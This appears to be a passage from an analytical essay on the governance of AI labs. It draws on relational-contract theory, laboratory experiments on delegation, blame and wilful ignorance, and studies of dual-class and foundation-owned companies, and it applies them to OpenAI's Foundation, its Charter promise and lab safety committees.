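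The same reasoning applies to a parent body and its subsidiary, such as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Suppose the Foundation believes a planned release would do 50 units of harm to the mission. If it intervenes, the company's executives will be less willing to tell it about problems early, and the Foundation values their openness at 10 units a year, or 90 in total. It therefore lets the release go ahead, though it would intervene if it expected 200 units of harm.

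A loan of authority thus has a built-in exception for very serious cases, which is roughly what people want from a mission guardian. But the point at which the guardian intervenes depends on how much it needs the executives' goodwill, which may have little to do with how much harm the public should tolerate. If the Foundation had its own experts and valued the executives' openness at only 4 a year, it would lose 36 by intervening, so it would stop the release that does 50 units of harm. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, reported in September that there was no public evidence of Foundation staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

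The executives also have promises to keep, because the Foundation depends on them for information. The two sides may settle into a comfortable arrangement in which the executives keep the Foundation informed and the Foundation rarely objects. This arrangement can be stable and still be bad for outsiders, because the self-enforcement condition includes only the parties' own gains and losses.

When authority is lent, a forum can still work out whom to question if it knows the terms. The executives can explain the decision, and the lender can explain why it didn't take the authority back. If the terms are informal and private, outsiders can't tell whether the executives exceeded them, and the lender can later choose which version of the terms to give. An agreement with an outside party makes lent authority harder to take back. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote the safety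 committee's power to halt releases into their 2025 agreements with OpenAI, so the Foundation's board can't quietly withdraw it.

### The best case for open terms

A detailed contract may cause conflict when something happens that it doesn't cover. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose that the parties write general principles into the contract, mainly loyalty (treating the other side's interests as comparable to one's own) and equity (seeking proportionate outcomes). They assume that most people already care about such norms to some extent and that formally agreeing to them makes people care more.

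The main example is a health authority that hires a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. The workload rises for a reason the contract doesn't cover. Suppose full help from the authority would cost it 50 and save the doctors 60. Without shared principles, the authority thinks it owes nothing and the doctors think it owes them everything. It gives no help, so the two sides lose the 10 they could have gained together. The doctors feel cheated of 60 and retaliate by working less cooperatively, which costs the authority, say, half of that, or 30, and brings the total loss to 40.

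Now suppose that the principles bring the two sides' views closer, so that the authority thinks it should provide 40 percent of the help and the doctors think it should provide 60 percent. The authority provides 40 percent, which wastes 6 of the possible gain. The doctors feel cheated of only 12, and the authority loses 6 from their retaliation. The total loss falls to 12. The principles reduce the loss by narrowing the disagreement about how much help is due, without specifying the amount.

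Frydlinger and Hart based the example on a real dispute on Vancouver Island in Canada. Under a conventional contract, the health authority gave the doctors no extra money as their workload grew, and some eventually refused responsibility for admitting patients from the emergency room. In 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges. In 2018 the two sides signed a contract based on guiding principles. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the number of patients fell by 60 percent. The contract had no provision for a pandemic, but the doctors agreed to shorter hours and less pay, which kept all of them employed.

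The evidence for the method is encouraging but weak. It comes mostly from interviews with people who chose the method and were happy with it. The new contract also changed several things at once, including how often the parties met, and nobody can know how well a better conventional contract would have worked. Frydlinger helped develop the method and advises companies on it, although he wasn't involved in the cases in the article.

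Gibbons and colleagues tested a similar idea in a laboratory. Pairs of participants played a buyer and a seller who traded repeatedly. They knew conditions would change after five rounds, but not how. Before trading, they had 15 minutes to agree by text message on how to play. Among the 60 pairs who received no special advice, almost all agreed on a rule, meaning a specific price and quality, and 30 percent also agreed on a broader principle. After the change, the pairs with a principle earned 1,752 points on average, compared with 1,348 for the pairs with only a rule.

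This doesn't show that principles caused the higher earnings, because more cooperative people may be more likely to think of principles. Gibbons and colleagues therefore encouraged another 61 pairs to consider principles. More of these pairs agreed on one, and more traded at the best quality immediately after the change. But some buyers paid less than their sellers expected, which led to conflict, and in the long run the encouraged pairs earned no more than the pairs without encouragement. Gibbons and colleagues suspect that many of the extra principles were of poor quality. A lab that copies a well-worded principle from another company may also gain little from it.

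Even in the successful pairs, the principle usually came with a specific rule as an example of how to apply it. Both players also knew who had to choose the price and who had to choose the quality. The experiment supports leaving open how to respond to new conditions, but not who has to respond.

*Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2010) describes another way to combine open and precise terms. Two companies developing a new drug together can't specify the product in advance because they don't yet know what it will be, but they can specify who must share what information, and when. Gilson and colleagues call this "braiding" because the formal duty to share information supports the informal cooperation on everything else. Each side learns how capable and honest the other is. Because this takes years, each partner also becomes harder to replace, which gives both a reason to behave well.

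Courts have only a small role in such a contract. They punish blatant cheating, such as secretly passing a partner's information to a competitor, but they don't force anyone to finish the project. Gilson and colleagues think heavy penalties would do harm, because if a court might declare one side solely to blame for a failure, both sides will focus on appearing to follow the written terms and stop paying attention to whether they are cooperating.

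Braiding addresses a weakness in the theory of relational contracts, which usually assumes that each party can see what the other has done. Gilson and colleagues point out that when uncertainty is high enough, the parties may be unable to tell whether an action was cooperative, and then informal enforcement fails along with formal enforcement. An AI lab's board is often in this position. It may not know whether a safety team's two weeks of testing were thorough. A braided charter could leave "safe enough" undefined but require the company to give the board all its test results ten days before a release and to report any serious incident within two days. Even a director who can't judge what is in a report can easily tell if it is late.

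### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, contains one of the most ambitious open-ended promises in the industry. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" lab is about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that lab and help it instead. The aim is to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Charter still contained the promise and that OpenAI had said little about its current view of it.

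There is a reasonable case for keeping such a promise general. Nobody in 2018 could have known which project would be ahead or what help it would need. The Charter also gives an example of a trigger: a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The successful pairs in the experiment similarly added a rule to their principle. The promise may also have affected who chose to work at OpenAI, even if the company never has to carry it out.

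It nevertheless does badly on the self-enforcement condition, because stopping would be very expensive. Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. Suppose stopping would cost the Foundation a quarter of that, or $50 billion. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reputation for keeping promises would have to be worth about $5.6 billion a year to the Foundation to outweigh the temptation to break this one. If outsiders would recognise a breach only 40 percent of the time, the figure rises to about $14 billion a year.

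The timing makes this worse, because the promise comes due only when someone is close to AGI. People who expect AGI to transform the economy have little reason to think their present business relationships will continue as before, so their discount factor for those relationships may be very low. At a factor of 0.5, the reputation would have to be worth $50 billion a year even if everyone recognised a breach. An idealistic board might keep the promise anyway, but mainly out of conviction, since the prospect of future dealings would add little incentive.

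Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a breach. They would have to know how close a rival was to AGI, which the rival would probably keep secret. They would have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, and OpenAI could always find grounds to disagree. OpenAI could also say that it was ahead of the rival, so the promise didn't apply. Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that he would call AGI.

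OpenAI also has not publicly named anyone to decide whether the conditions are met. The Foundation's board, the company's board and the safety committee could each reasonably expect one of the others to raise the matter. If none of them did, it would be hard to say which had broken the promise. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, so there is no past practice to consult either. Ordinary relational contracts become clearer as the parties deal with one problem after another, but OpenAI would probably have to keep this promise only once.

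The Vancouver doctors met their partner regularly and could refuse to work with it. OpenAI made its promise to humanity in general, which has no such relationship with it. Customers can leave, but one person who cancels a subscription to protest a race achieves almost nothing. Investors deal with OpenAI repeatedly, but most of them would lose money if it stopped. A rival lab would have a strong interest in the promise, but an accusation from a competitor is easy to dismiss. Employees are the most plausible enforcers, since a lab can't work without them. They showed their power in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but they used it to bring back a chief executive whom the nonprofit's board had removed.

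Braiding suggests a more modest version that would be easier to enforce. OpenAI could keep the broad promise and name one body, perhaps the safety committee, to decide twice a year whether any other project meets the conditions and to publish its reasons. It could also agree with other labs on what "assisting" would involve, such as lending staff or computing power. The agreements with the attorneys general already require the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to explain how it has prepared to carry it out. The attorneys general can check whether OpenAI has answered more easily than they can judge whether a rival is close to AGI.

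## Experiments on delegation, vague wording and blame

A vague division of power does more harm if people can use it to escape blame than if observers see through the attempt. Economists have studied both possibilities in laboratory games played for real money. Most are variants of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum and the recipient has no say. Researchers add a feature of real organisations, such as a subordinate who can take the decision or a fact the decider can choose not to look up. They measure whether deciders share less and whether other people blame them less.

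### Passing the decision to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had 920 students in Zurich play seven versions of such a game. In the main version, groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The fair split gave everybody 5 points. The unfair split gave 9 each to the decider and a potential delegate, and 1 each to two recipients. The decider could choose a split or leave the choice to the delegate, who couldn't refuse. One recipient could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher treat these deductions as a measure of blame.

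Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, the decider lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. The recipients knew exactly what each person had done, so confusion can't explain the difference. Deciders seem to have foreseen it, since 56 percent delegated when recipients could punish, compared with only 17 percent in a version without punishment.

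In a ten-round version where players changed groups every round, the pattern of punishment stayed stable, and recipients did not become stricter with deciders as they gained experience. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula for this pattern that divides blame according to how much each person raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose a recipient initially sees a 20 percent chance of an unfair split. The decider delegates, which raises it to 40 percent, and the delegate then makes it certain. The decider caused 20 of the 80 percentage points of increase, so the formula assigns the decider a quarter of the blame. Deciders who delegated did receive about a quarter of the combined punishment. The formula explained punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes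 or unkind intentions.

The formula gives a different result when the delegate's choice is predictable. If delegating had raised the chance of an unfair split from 20 to 95 percent, the decider would deserve 75/80, or 94 percent, of the blame. By this standard, a chief executive who leaves a release decision to a colleague known for approving everything keeps nearly all the responsibility.

### Intermediaries with little power

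However, people don't always apply this standard. In her doctoral thesis, Oexl gives the example of the drug company Merck, which sold the patent for a cancer drug to a smaller company, Ovation. Ovation then raised the drug's price more than tenfold. The public generally didn't blame Merck, although Ovation may have needed a higher price to recover what it had paid for the patent.

Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, tested whether people blame an intermediary who can't prevent an unfair outcome. They recruited 236 participants in Santa Barbara, California. A decider could divide $20 equally among four people or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave $9 each to the decider and the intermediary, and left one recipient with $2 and the other with nothing. If the decider delegated, the intermediary could choose only which recipient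 got the $2.

An unfair split was already certain by then, so the formula assigned the intermediary no blame. Recipients nonetheless deducted $1.72 from the intermediary after delegation, up from $0.95 when the decider had chosen directly. The decider's punishment fell from $2.58 to $1.92. In a second version, the intermediary could only press a button that picked one of the unfair splits at random. The decider's punishment fell by a similar amount, though the smaller sample makes this less certain. The intermediary's punishment hardly changed.

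In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), the first player delegated through a sale instead. This player owned the right to divide $10 with a poorer player, and could sell it to an intermediary. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's payoff at no cost. Although the poorer player got nothing in either case, the 64 participants deducted an average of $5.22 from a first player who kept the whole $10 and $4.30 from one who sold the right for $10.

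The table compares the three experiments. Amounts for Bartling and Fischbacher are in points and the others are in dollars, so only the percentages are comparable. In the second row, the decider left the choice to a computerised die.

| Experiment | What the intermediary could do | Decider's punishment: direct | Decider's punishment: through intermediary | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Choose the fair or the unfair split | 4.27 | 1.31 | 69% |
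| Bartling and Fischbacher, die | Nothing, since the die decided | 4.64 | 2.98 | 36% |
| Oexl and Grossman | Choose which recipient lost more | 2.58 | 1.92 | 26% |
| Oexl and Grossman, button | Start a random draw | 2.17 | 1.64 | 24% |
| Coffman | Pass nothing on without making a loss | 5.22 | 4.30 | 18% |

Deciders avoided the most blame when they delegated to someone with real power, but they avoided some blame in every version. The games also differ in other ways, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

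When Oexl and Grossman's intermediary had a choice, the combined deductions from decider and intermediary were almost the same with delegation ($3.64) as without it ($3.53), so the blame moved from one to the other. Delegation reduced the combined deductions from $3.23 to $2.84 when the intermediary only pressed a button, and from 4.99 to 3.66 points when the die decided. Some of the blame disappeared in these two versions, which resembles a small responsibility gap.

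A safety committee that could only choose whether to release a dangerous model on Tuesday or Thursday would be in the position of Oexl and Grossman's intermediary. It would take some of the blame for the release, leaving less for the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to halt a release. If it can use that power in practice, it is closer to the delegate in the Zurich experiment.

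People who join a weak committee may underestimate how much blame they will take. Oexl reports that a small group of intermediaries predicted their own punishment would be $0.37 higher after delegation, but it was $0.77 higher. She argues that a principal may have to compensate an intermediary for taking the blame. Participants in the experiment couldn't turn the role down, but a prospective committee member can ask for more power before accepting.

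### When observers reject the excuse

The legal scholar Adam Hill objected that these games might not measure blame at all, because participants may not think an unequal split is wrong. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (2015), he therefore asked people to rate blame directly. They read short stories in which a legislature either made an unpopular policy itself or left it to an agency, then rated how much blame each deserved. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it delegated, even if the agency was powerless to change the result. The earlier findings are thus less likely to depend on the dictator game.

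An impersonal process can also reduce blame. *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017) found that sellers punished a buyer less for a low price when an auction set it than when the buyer dictated the same price. A lab that says competition forced it to release a model early may likewise receive less blame, even though it chose to compete.

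Acting through someone else doesn't always reduce punishment by much, and it can increase it. In another of Coffman's games, which involved taking money instead of selling a right, using a third party reduced punishment only from $4.08 to $3.67, a difference that could easily be chance. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting Blame*, found that using a messenger could backfire. When a spokesperson announced an unfair split and blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decider more often and more heavily. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while deciders tended to explain why the split was necessary. Recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

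Oexl cites a study by Paharia and colleagues in which people judged indirect wrongdoing more leniently only if they saw one case at a time. A forum could therefore ask how it would judge the same release if the chief executive had approved it personally. This comparison is unlikely to remove the whole effect, because the recipients in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment set punishments for every case, direct and delegated, and still spared deciders who delegated.

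Observers may also be lenient for personal reasons. Coffman's participants played every role in turn, and those who sold the right to divide the money were more lenient towards others who did the same. This is a reason to be cautious about a forum whose members also sit on the company's board, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors do.

### Whether delegation makes outcomes worse

Delegation can shift blame to the delegate without changing how people treat the recipients. In the Zurich experiment, 12 of the 20 delegates who faced possible punishment chose the fair split. When punishment was possible, 61 percent of all groups ended with a fair split, almost the same as the 63 percent in a version where nobody could delegate. Without punishment, the share was 20 percent with delegation and 35 percent without it, but with only about 35 groups in each version, this difference could be due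 to chance. A lab may therefore lose little by giving release decisions to a named safety officer, as long as some forum can punish the officer for a bad decision.

In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only following orders.

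In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Hamman and colleagues had found the opposite. One explanation may be that the most selfish principals preferred to keep control. Another may be that Hamman and colleagues' agents depended on being hired again, which gave them a reason to please the principal. If the second explanation is right, it matters whether a lab's chief executive can replace the person who assesses safety.

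In a more recent experiment, Szymczak (2026) let agents choose how hard to work and how much to transfer to a third party, under unenforceable contracts. On average, the agents took money from the third party, although economists often worry that managers with this freedom will be too generous with the owners' money. Agents with more prosocial attitudes were no more generous. Anthropic's directors have a similar freedom, because they must weigh the public's interests without fixed weights. The experiment suggests that permission to help outsiders may not be enough. However, the contract terms did influence what agents did, so a stated target may be useful even if no court would enforce it.

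### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid blame by not finding out what their decisions do to others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had deciders choose between $6 and $5 for themselves, a choice that also determined whether a recipient got $1 or $5. In the baseline version, deciders could see that taking the $6 would leave the recipient with $1. In another version, they didn't know which option was better for the recipient, but could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent chose without clicking. Deciders in this version were significantly less generous than in the baseline, and Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

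This finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, avoided the information. But the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent, and some experiments with Norwegian participants and on donations and trust did not find the usual effect. Inattention may also explain some of the ignorance.

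Small changes in procedure explain part of the variation in how often people remain ignorant. In an experiment Grossman published in 2014, ignorance was most common when participants had to ask for the information, less common when they had to choose whether to see it, and least common when they would see it unless they declined. If directors behave similarly, a rule that sends every test result to the board will do more to keep them informed than a right to request results. It would also remove ignorance of the results as an excuse. Grossman and Hua cite evidence that ignorance can still protect people from blame, whereas Thompson would hold officials responsible for ignorance they have cultivated.

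Dana and colleagues also tested shared control. The selfish outcome took effect only if two deciders both chose it, so either could have prevented it alone. People again behaved less generously than in the baseline. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a lab in which either of two bodies can halt a release.

A second veto can fail if each committee becomes less careful because the other is there. Suppose a single committee would approve a dangerous model 30 percent of the time. Two committees that each did so independently would both approve it only 9 percent of the time. But if each became less careful and approved such models 60 percent of the time, both would do so 36 percent of the time. The second veto helps only if each committee's approval rate stays below about 55 percent, the square root of 0.3.

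### Favourable readings and vague messages

Deciders who do look at the information may still interpret it to suit themselves. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, had deciders choose between a fairly equal split and an unfair one that gave the recipient a smaller payment that depended on a lottery. Sometimes deciders knew that the lottery had a 50 percent chance of paying out, and sometimes the odds were ambiguous. People usually dislike ambiguous odds, but more deciders chose the unfair split when the odds were ambiguous. An earlier version of the study, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, reports that deciders also estimated the ambiguous risk more favourably.

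*Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, 2019) found that people used uncertainty as an excuse to give less to charity, to about the same extent whether or not they knew the odds. A lab that replaced "unlikely to cause serious harm" with "a 3 percent chance" might still find reasons to go ahead, but a forum could at least check afterwards whether the estimate was reasonable.

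Vague messages can also hide bad news from somebody else. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) studied pairs of players who could each contribute to a shared project. Only the first player, the leader, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both would gain if both contributed, but the second player would do better by letting the leader contribute alone. The leader therefore had a reason to exaggerate the value. Leaders often lied when messages had to be precise. When vague messages were allowed, leaders used them for the intermediate value but not for the high one.

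Second players could have inferred the intermediate value from the vagueness, but they didn't seem to realise this. Their mistake was harmless in the game because both players gained from cooperating. It would be more serious if a company gave its board exact scores for the tests a model passed and described its results on the others as "broadly satisfactory".

### Fixed terms and flexible ones

These results favour precise terms, but precision can be a disadvantage when circumstances change. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) measured this trade-off in *Contracts as Reference Points*. Buyers could offer sellers either a fixed price or a range from which the buyer would later choose. The flexible contract allowed trade even if the seller's costs turned out to be high, while the fixed price sometimes made trade impossible. If people cared only about money, the flexible contract would have been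 better.

Sellers under flexible contracts were much more likely to deliver lower quality, even though they gained nothing by it. A seller who hopes for the top of the price range feels cheated by a price near the bottom, and a fixed price mostly avoids this. Many buyers chose the fixed price even though it meant losing some trades. Frydlinger and Hart describe the same kind of retaliation as the sellers' in the dispute between the Vancouver Island doctors and their health authority.

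Suppose a lab promises its safety team between 5 and 20 percent of its computing power. If the team expects 20 percent and gets 5, its members may work less cooperatively or leave. A fixed 10 percent would avoid this conflict, but might be far too little after a serious incident. The lab could set a fixed minimum and name a person who can raise it. In the experiment, flexibility caused conflict even though authority was clear, since everyone knew that the buyer would set the price.

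### From students to directors

The participants in these experiments were mostly students with little at stake. Those in Oexl and Grossman's study earned $11.09 on average, including $6 for turning up. Participants were anonymous, usually played once, and had no lawyers or legal duties. The researchers also assigned the roles, whereas directors choose to take theirs.

Blame-shifting through a delegate is the mechanism most likely to hold despite these differences. It appears in several games and in Hill's stories about government, lasts for ten rounds, and works on observers who know all the facts. Higher stakes could strengthen the motive, since delegating spared a decider in Zurich about $7 in punishment but might save a chief executive's career. But observers also have more reason to investigate when the harm is serious, and over several incidents they may learn that the same executive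 delegated the decision each time.

Blame-shifting probably matters less in court than elsewhere. Recipients in the Zurich experiment could punish whomever they liked, but a judge has to determine who owed which duty and can hold a superior liable for failing to supervise. Journalists, employees and voters are freer to follow their impressions, so a lab's leaders may find it easier to shift blame in public than in a lawsuit.

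Wilful ignorance has been replicated the most, but it is less certain to carry over to a boardroom. Directors have a legal duty to inform themselves, and minutes may show what they failed to ask. However, they decide in groups, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when their peers share it. Laboratory results vary too widely to predict how often directors would avoid information, though they support sending it to them by default.

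The findings on ambiguous odds, vague messages and flexible prices are only suggestive for AI labs. The second player in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' game couldn't ask the leader what a vague message meant, but a director can ask for a missing test score and vote against the release if it doesn't arrive. Parties to a real contract can also renegotiate terms that cause resentment.

The delegation experiments also don't test unclear authority, the kind of ambiguity that matters most here, because their players always knew who had the right to decide and who had used it. A researcher could test it by giving two people overlapping rights to choose the split, hiding which of them chose, and letting each tell the recipients that the other did.

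## Studies of companies with dual-class shares or foundation owners

Dual-class companies are a useful comparison for AI labs because power in them is unequally divided but it is usually clear who holds it. A founder whose shares carry extra votes can overrule the other shareholders, and this is public knowledge. If such companies treat outsiders badly, the likely cause is concentrated power rather than confusion about who holds it. Nearly a thousand dual-class companies went public in the United States between 1980 and 2025, so economists have plenty of data on them.

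If a founder owns 15 percent of a company, and her shares have ten votes each while everybody else's have one, she casts 64 percent of the votes. Economists call the gap between her share of the votes and her share of the profits the "wedge". If she spends $10 million of the company's money on a private jet, she bears $1.5 million of the cost, and nobody can outvote her. In a company with one vote per share, a person with 64 percent of the votes would bear $6.4 million. At ten votes to one, a founder needs slightly more than 9 percent of the shares for a majority of the votes.

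The legal scholars Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that dual-class shares can make it hard to identify a controlling shareholder. A founder with 40 percent of the votes may or may not control the company, depending on how many other shareholders vote and whether they agree with each other.

### When insiders have more votes than shares

For *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies. In these companies, unlike ordinary ones, votes and claims on profits don't rise and fall together, so researchers can estimate their effects separately. They found that a company was worth more when its insiders (officers and directors) had larger claims on its profits, and less when they had more votes. Companies choose their own share structure, which could distort the comparison. The three also ran regressions designed to correct for this,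 but their strong evidence comes from the simpler regressions without the correction.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to find out how outside shareholders lose money. Their main sample covers 503 companies from 1995 to 2003. On average, insiders held 67 percent of the votes and 39 percent of the claims on profits. They divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the claims on profits at each company, and compared companies with higher and lower ratios.

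Chief executives earned about $1 million more a year at companies where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, against a sample average of $3.5 million. When these companies announced a takeover, their shares did about one percentage point worse over five days. An extra dollar of cash held by these companies was worth 8 cents less to outside shareholders, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. This last result is statistically weaker.

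Another of their tests, which bears more directly on accountability, examined whether managers drop a takeover when investors dislike it and the buyer's share price falls. Among the deals that investors received worst, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3 percent at companies with the lowest ratios of managers' votes to their shares and 0.6 percent at those with the highest. The sample contains only 24 withdrawn deals, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect if criticism matters less to people who can't lose their jobs over it.

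Outsiders could see who controlled these companies, but that alone didn't protect them. The study included no companies with unclear control, so it doesn't show whether ambiguity would have made things better or worse.

### How founder control ages

A founder's control may help a company at first and become a burden later. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) matched each of 563 US dual-class companies with a single-class company of similar size in the same industry that went public within two years of it. When several companies qualified, Cremers and colleagues chose the one closest in profitability. They then compared Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

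At the end of the year in which they went public, dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches, a premium of 14 percent. The premium had disappeared after five years, and after about seven the dual-class companies were worth less than their matches. Once Cremers and colleagues controlled for other differences, the discount settled at about 0.2 in Q. In two of their three robustness checks, the discount appeared only after nine years.

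They explain the pattern by treating a dual-class company's Q as the Q of a comparable ordinary company, plus what it gains by protecting the founder's vision, minus what it loses because insiders serve themselves. The initial difference of 0.39 could be a gain of 0.60 minus a loss of 0.21. If the gain later shrank to 0.10 and the loss grew to 0.30, the result would be a discount of 0.20.

Some evidence supports both parts. The early premium was concentrated in companies run by relatively young founders, who presumably still had a vision to carry out. The wedge tends to widen as founders and early investors sell shares, and companies where it widened lost value sharply. Kim and Michaely found that ageing dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labour productivity, so the decline isn't only a change in investors' mood.

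But Cremers and colleagues point out that dual-class shares may not cause the early premium. Founders can insist on keeping control when investors are very eager to buy shares in their companies, and that enthusiasm may later fade for reasons unrelated to the share structure.

Investors still accept founder control. The finance professor Jay Ritter keeps a widely used record of companies' first share sales. His *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) shows that 15 of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, as did 37 of all 90 companies that went public. The table compares buyers' average returns over the three years after the first day of trading with returns on similar stocks.

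| Companies that went public, 1980–2024 | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Tech | +18.6% | −2.4% |
| Other | −12.1% | −13.8% |
| All | −1.9% | −9.7% |

The top row is consistent with the finding about ageing, because Ritter follows each company for at most three years and the discount appears after seven or more. Almost all of the advantage also comes from 309 tech companies, and an average return can be positive even when most companies do badly. For example, if nine stocks halve and a tenth rises to seven times its starting price, the average return is 15 percent. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that dual-class shares are a bad deal for tech investors from the start.

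### Vision and entrenchment

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argued against founder control with no end date. As Cremers and colleagues summarise the argument, the founder's special skills matter less as the company matures, while the temptation to misuse control grows as the founder sells shares. The founder also has little reason to give up control voluntarily, and selling shares reduces that reason further, even as the case for keeping control weakens. For example, if moving to one vote per share would make a company worth $1 billion more, a founder with 10 percent of the shares would gain $100 million. If control is worth $200 million to her, she will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $900 million. With 30 percent of the shares, she would gain $300 million and agree to the change.

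The record fits this prediction. Only about 20 percent of dual-class companies moved to a single class within ten years of going public. ISS (2019), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that shareholder proposals to abolish dual-class shares rarely pass, because the people with the extra votes oppose them. Without the votes of directors and officers, median support would have been about 60 percent. In Bovens's terms, the shareholders who want a change are a forum that can pass judgement but can't impose consequences.

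Goshen and Hamdani took the other side in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), arguing that founders often want control for an honest reason, to carry out a plan that investors don't understand or believe in. Suppose a project costs $100 million, and the founder expects it to bring in $300 million while investors expect $60 million. Investors would stop the project if they could. If the founder has control and is right, everyone profits in proportion to their shares. On this view, a rule that lets investors remove the founder whenever they disagree with her would destroy what they paid for when they backed her.

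The two sides disagree mainly about how long a founder's vision lasts and who should decide when it has ended. The data don't settle this. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) judge the research on the value of dual-class shares inconclusive, and suggest this may be partly because economists have focused on entrenchment and neglected founders' visions.

Both arguments cover only gains and losses to shareholders, but an AI lab's decisions also affect people outside the company. A founder with secure control can delay a profitable model that she considers dangerous, and investors can't overrule her. She can also release a dangerous model that investors would rather hold back. Control protects her vision in both cases, and people outside the company depend on that vision being good.

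### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the extra votes at a set time or after a set event. Bebchuk and Kastiel favour letting shareholders without a stake in the founder's control vote on whether to extend the extra votes. Cremers and colleagues think their evidence supports holding such a vote about seven years after a company goes public, though their robustness checks are also consistent with nine years.

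Kim and Michaely found that most of the sunset clauses companies have adopted are ineffective, and concluded that a clause would work only if it depended on the company's age or gave the other shareholders a periodic right to end the extra votes. A clause that takes effect only when the founder leaves may not do so for many years. Among dual-class companies with a founder in a top position when they went public, 88 percent still had that founder as a manager or director eight years later. Anthropic's founder share has a clause of this kind. According to Lichtenberg, the share lapses only after the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

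Another approach is to limit the gap between a controller's voting power and her ownership stake. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel consider rules that would require controllers to keep a minimum fraction of the shares. A founder would stay in charge but bear more of the financial losses from her mistakes.

An ordinary sunset clause would be an odd remedy for a lab's safety problems, because it hands power to shareholders. If the founder has been holding back a risky product, the shareholders may be the people who want it released. A lab could keep the periodic review but give the decision to someone with no financial interest in the next release, such as a public official.

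### Companies that a foundation owns

The gap between control and ownership is widest in companies that a nonprofit foundation controls, because the foundation's directors may have full control without owning any shares. Many large companies in Northern Europe have such an owner. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Typically the founder gave the shares to the foundation late in life so that the company would survive. The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors, and shareholders can't remove them.

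Most comparisons find foundation-owned companies about as profitable as other companies, and some find them more profitable, contrary to what the jet example would suggest. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. Return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns, was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher at foundation-owned companies than at similar companies with other owners. Investors also reacted better to takeovers announced by foundation-owned companies, while Masulis and colleagues found the opposite at companies where insiders had a large wedge.

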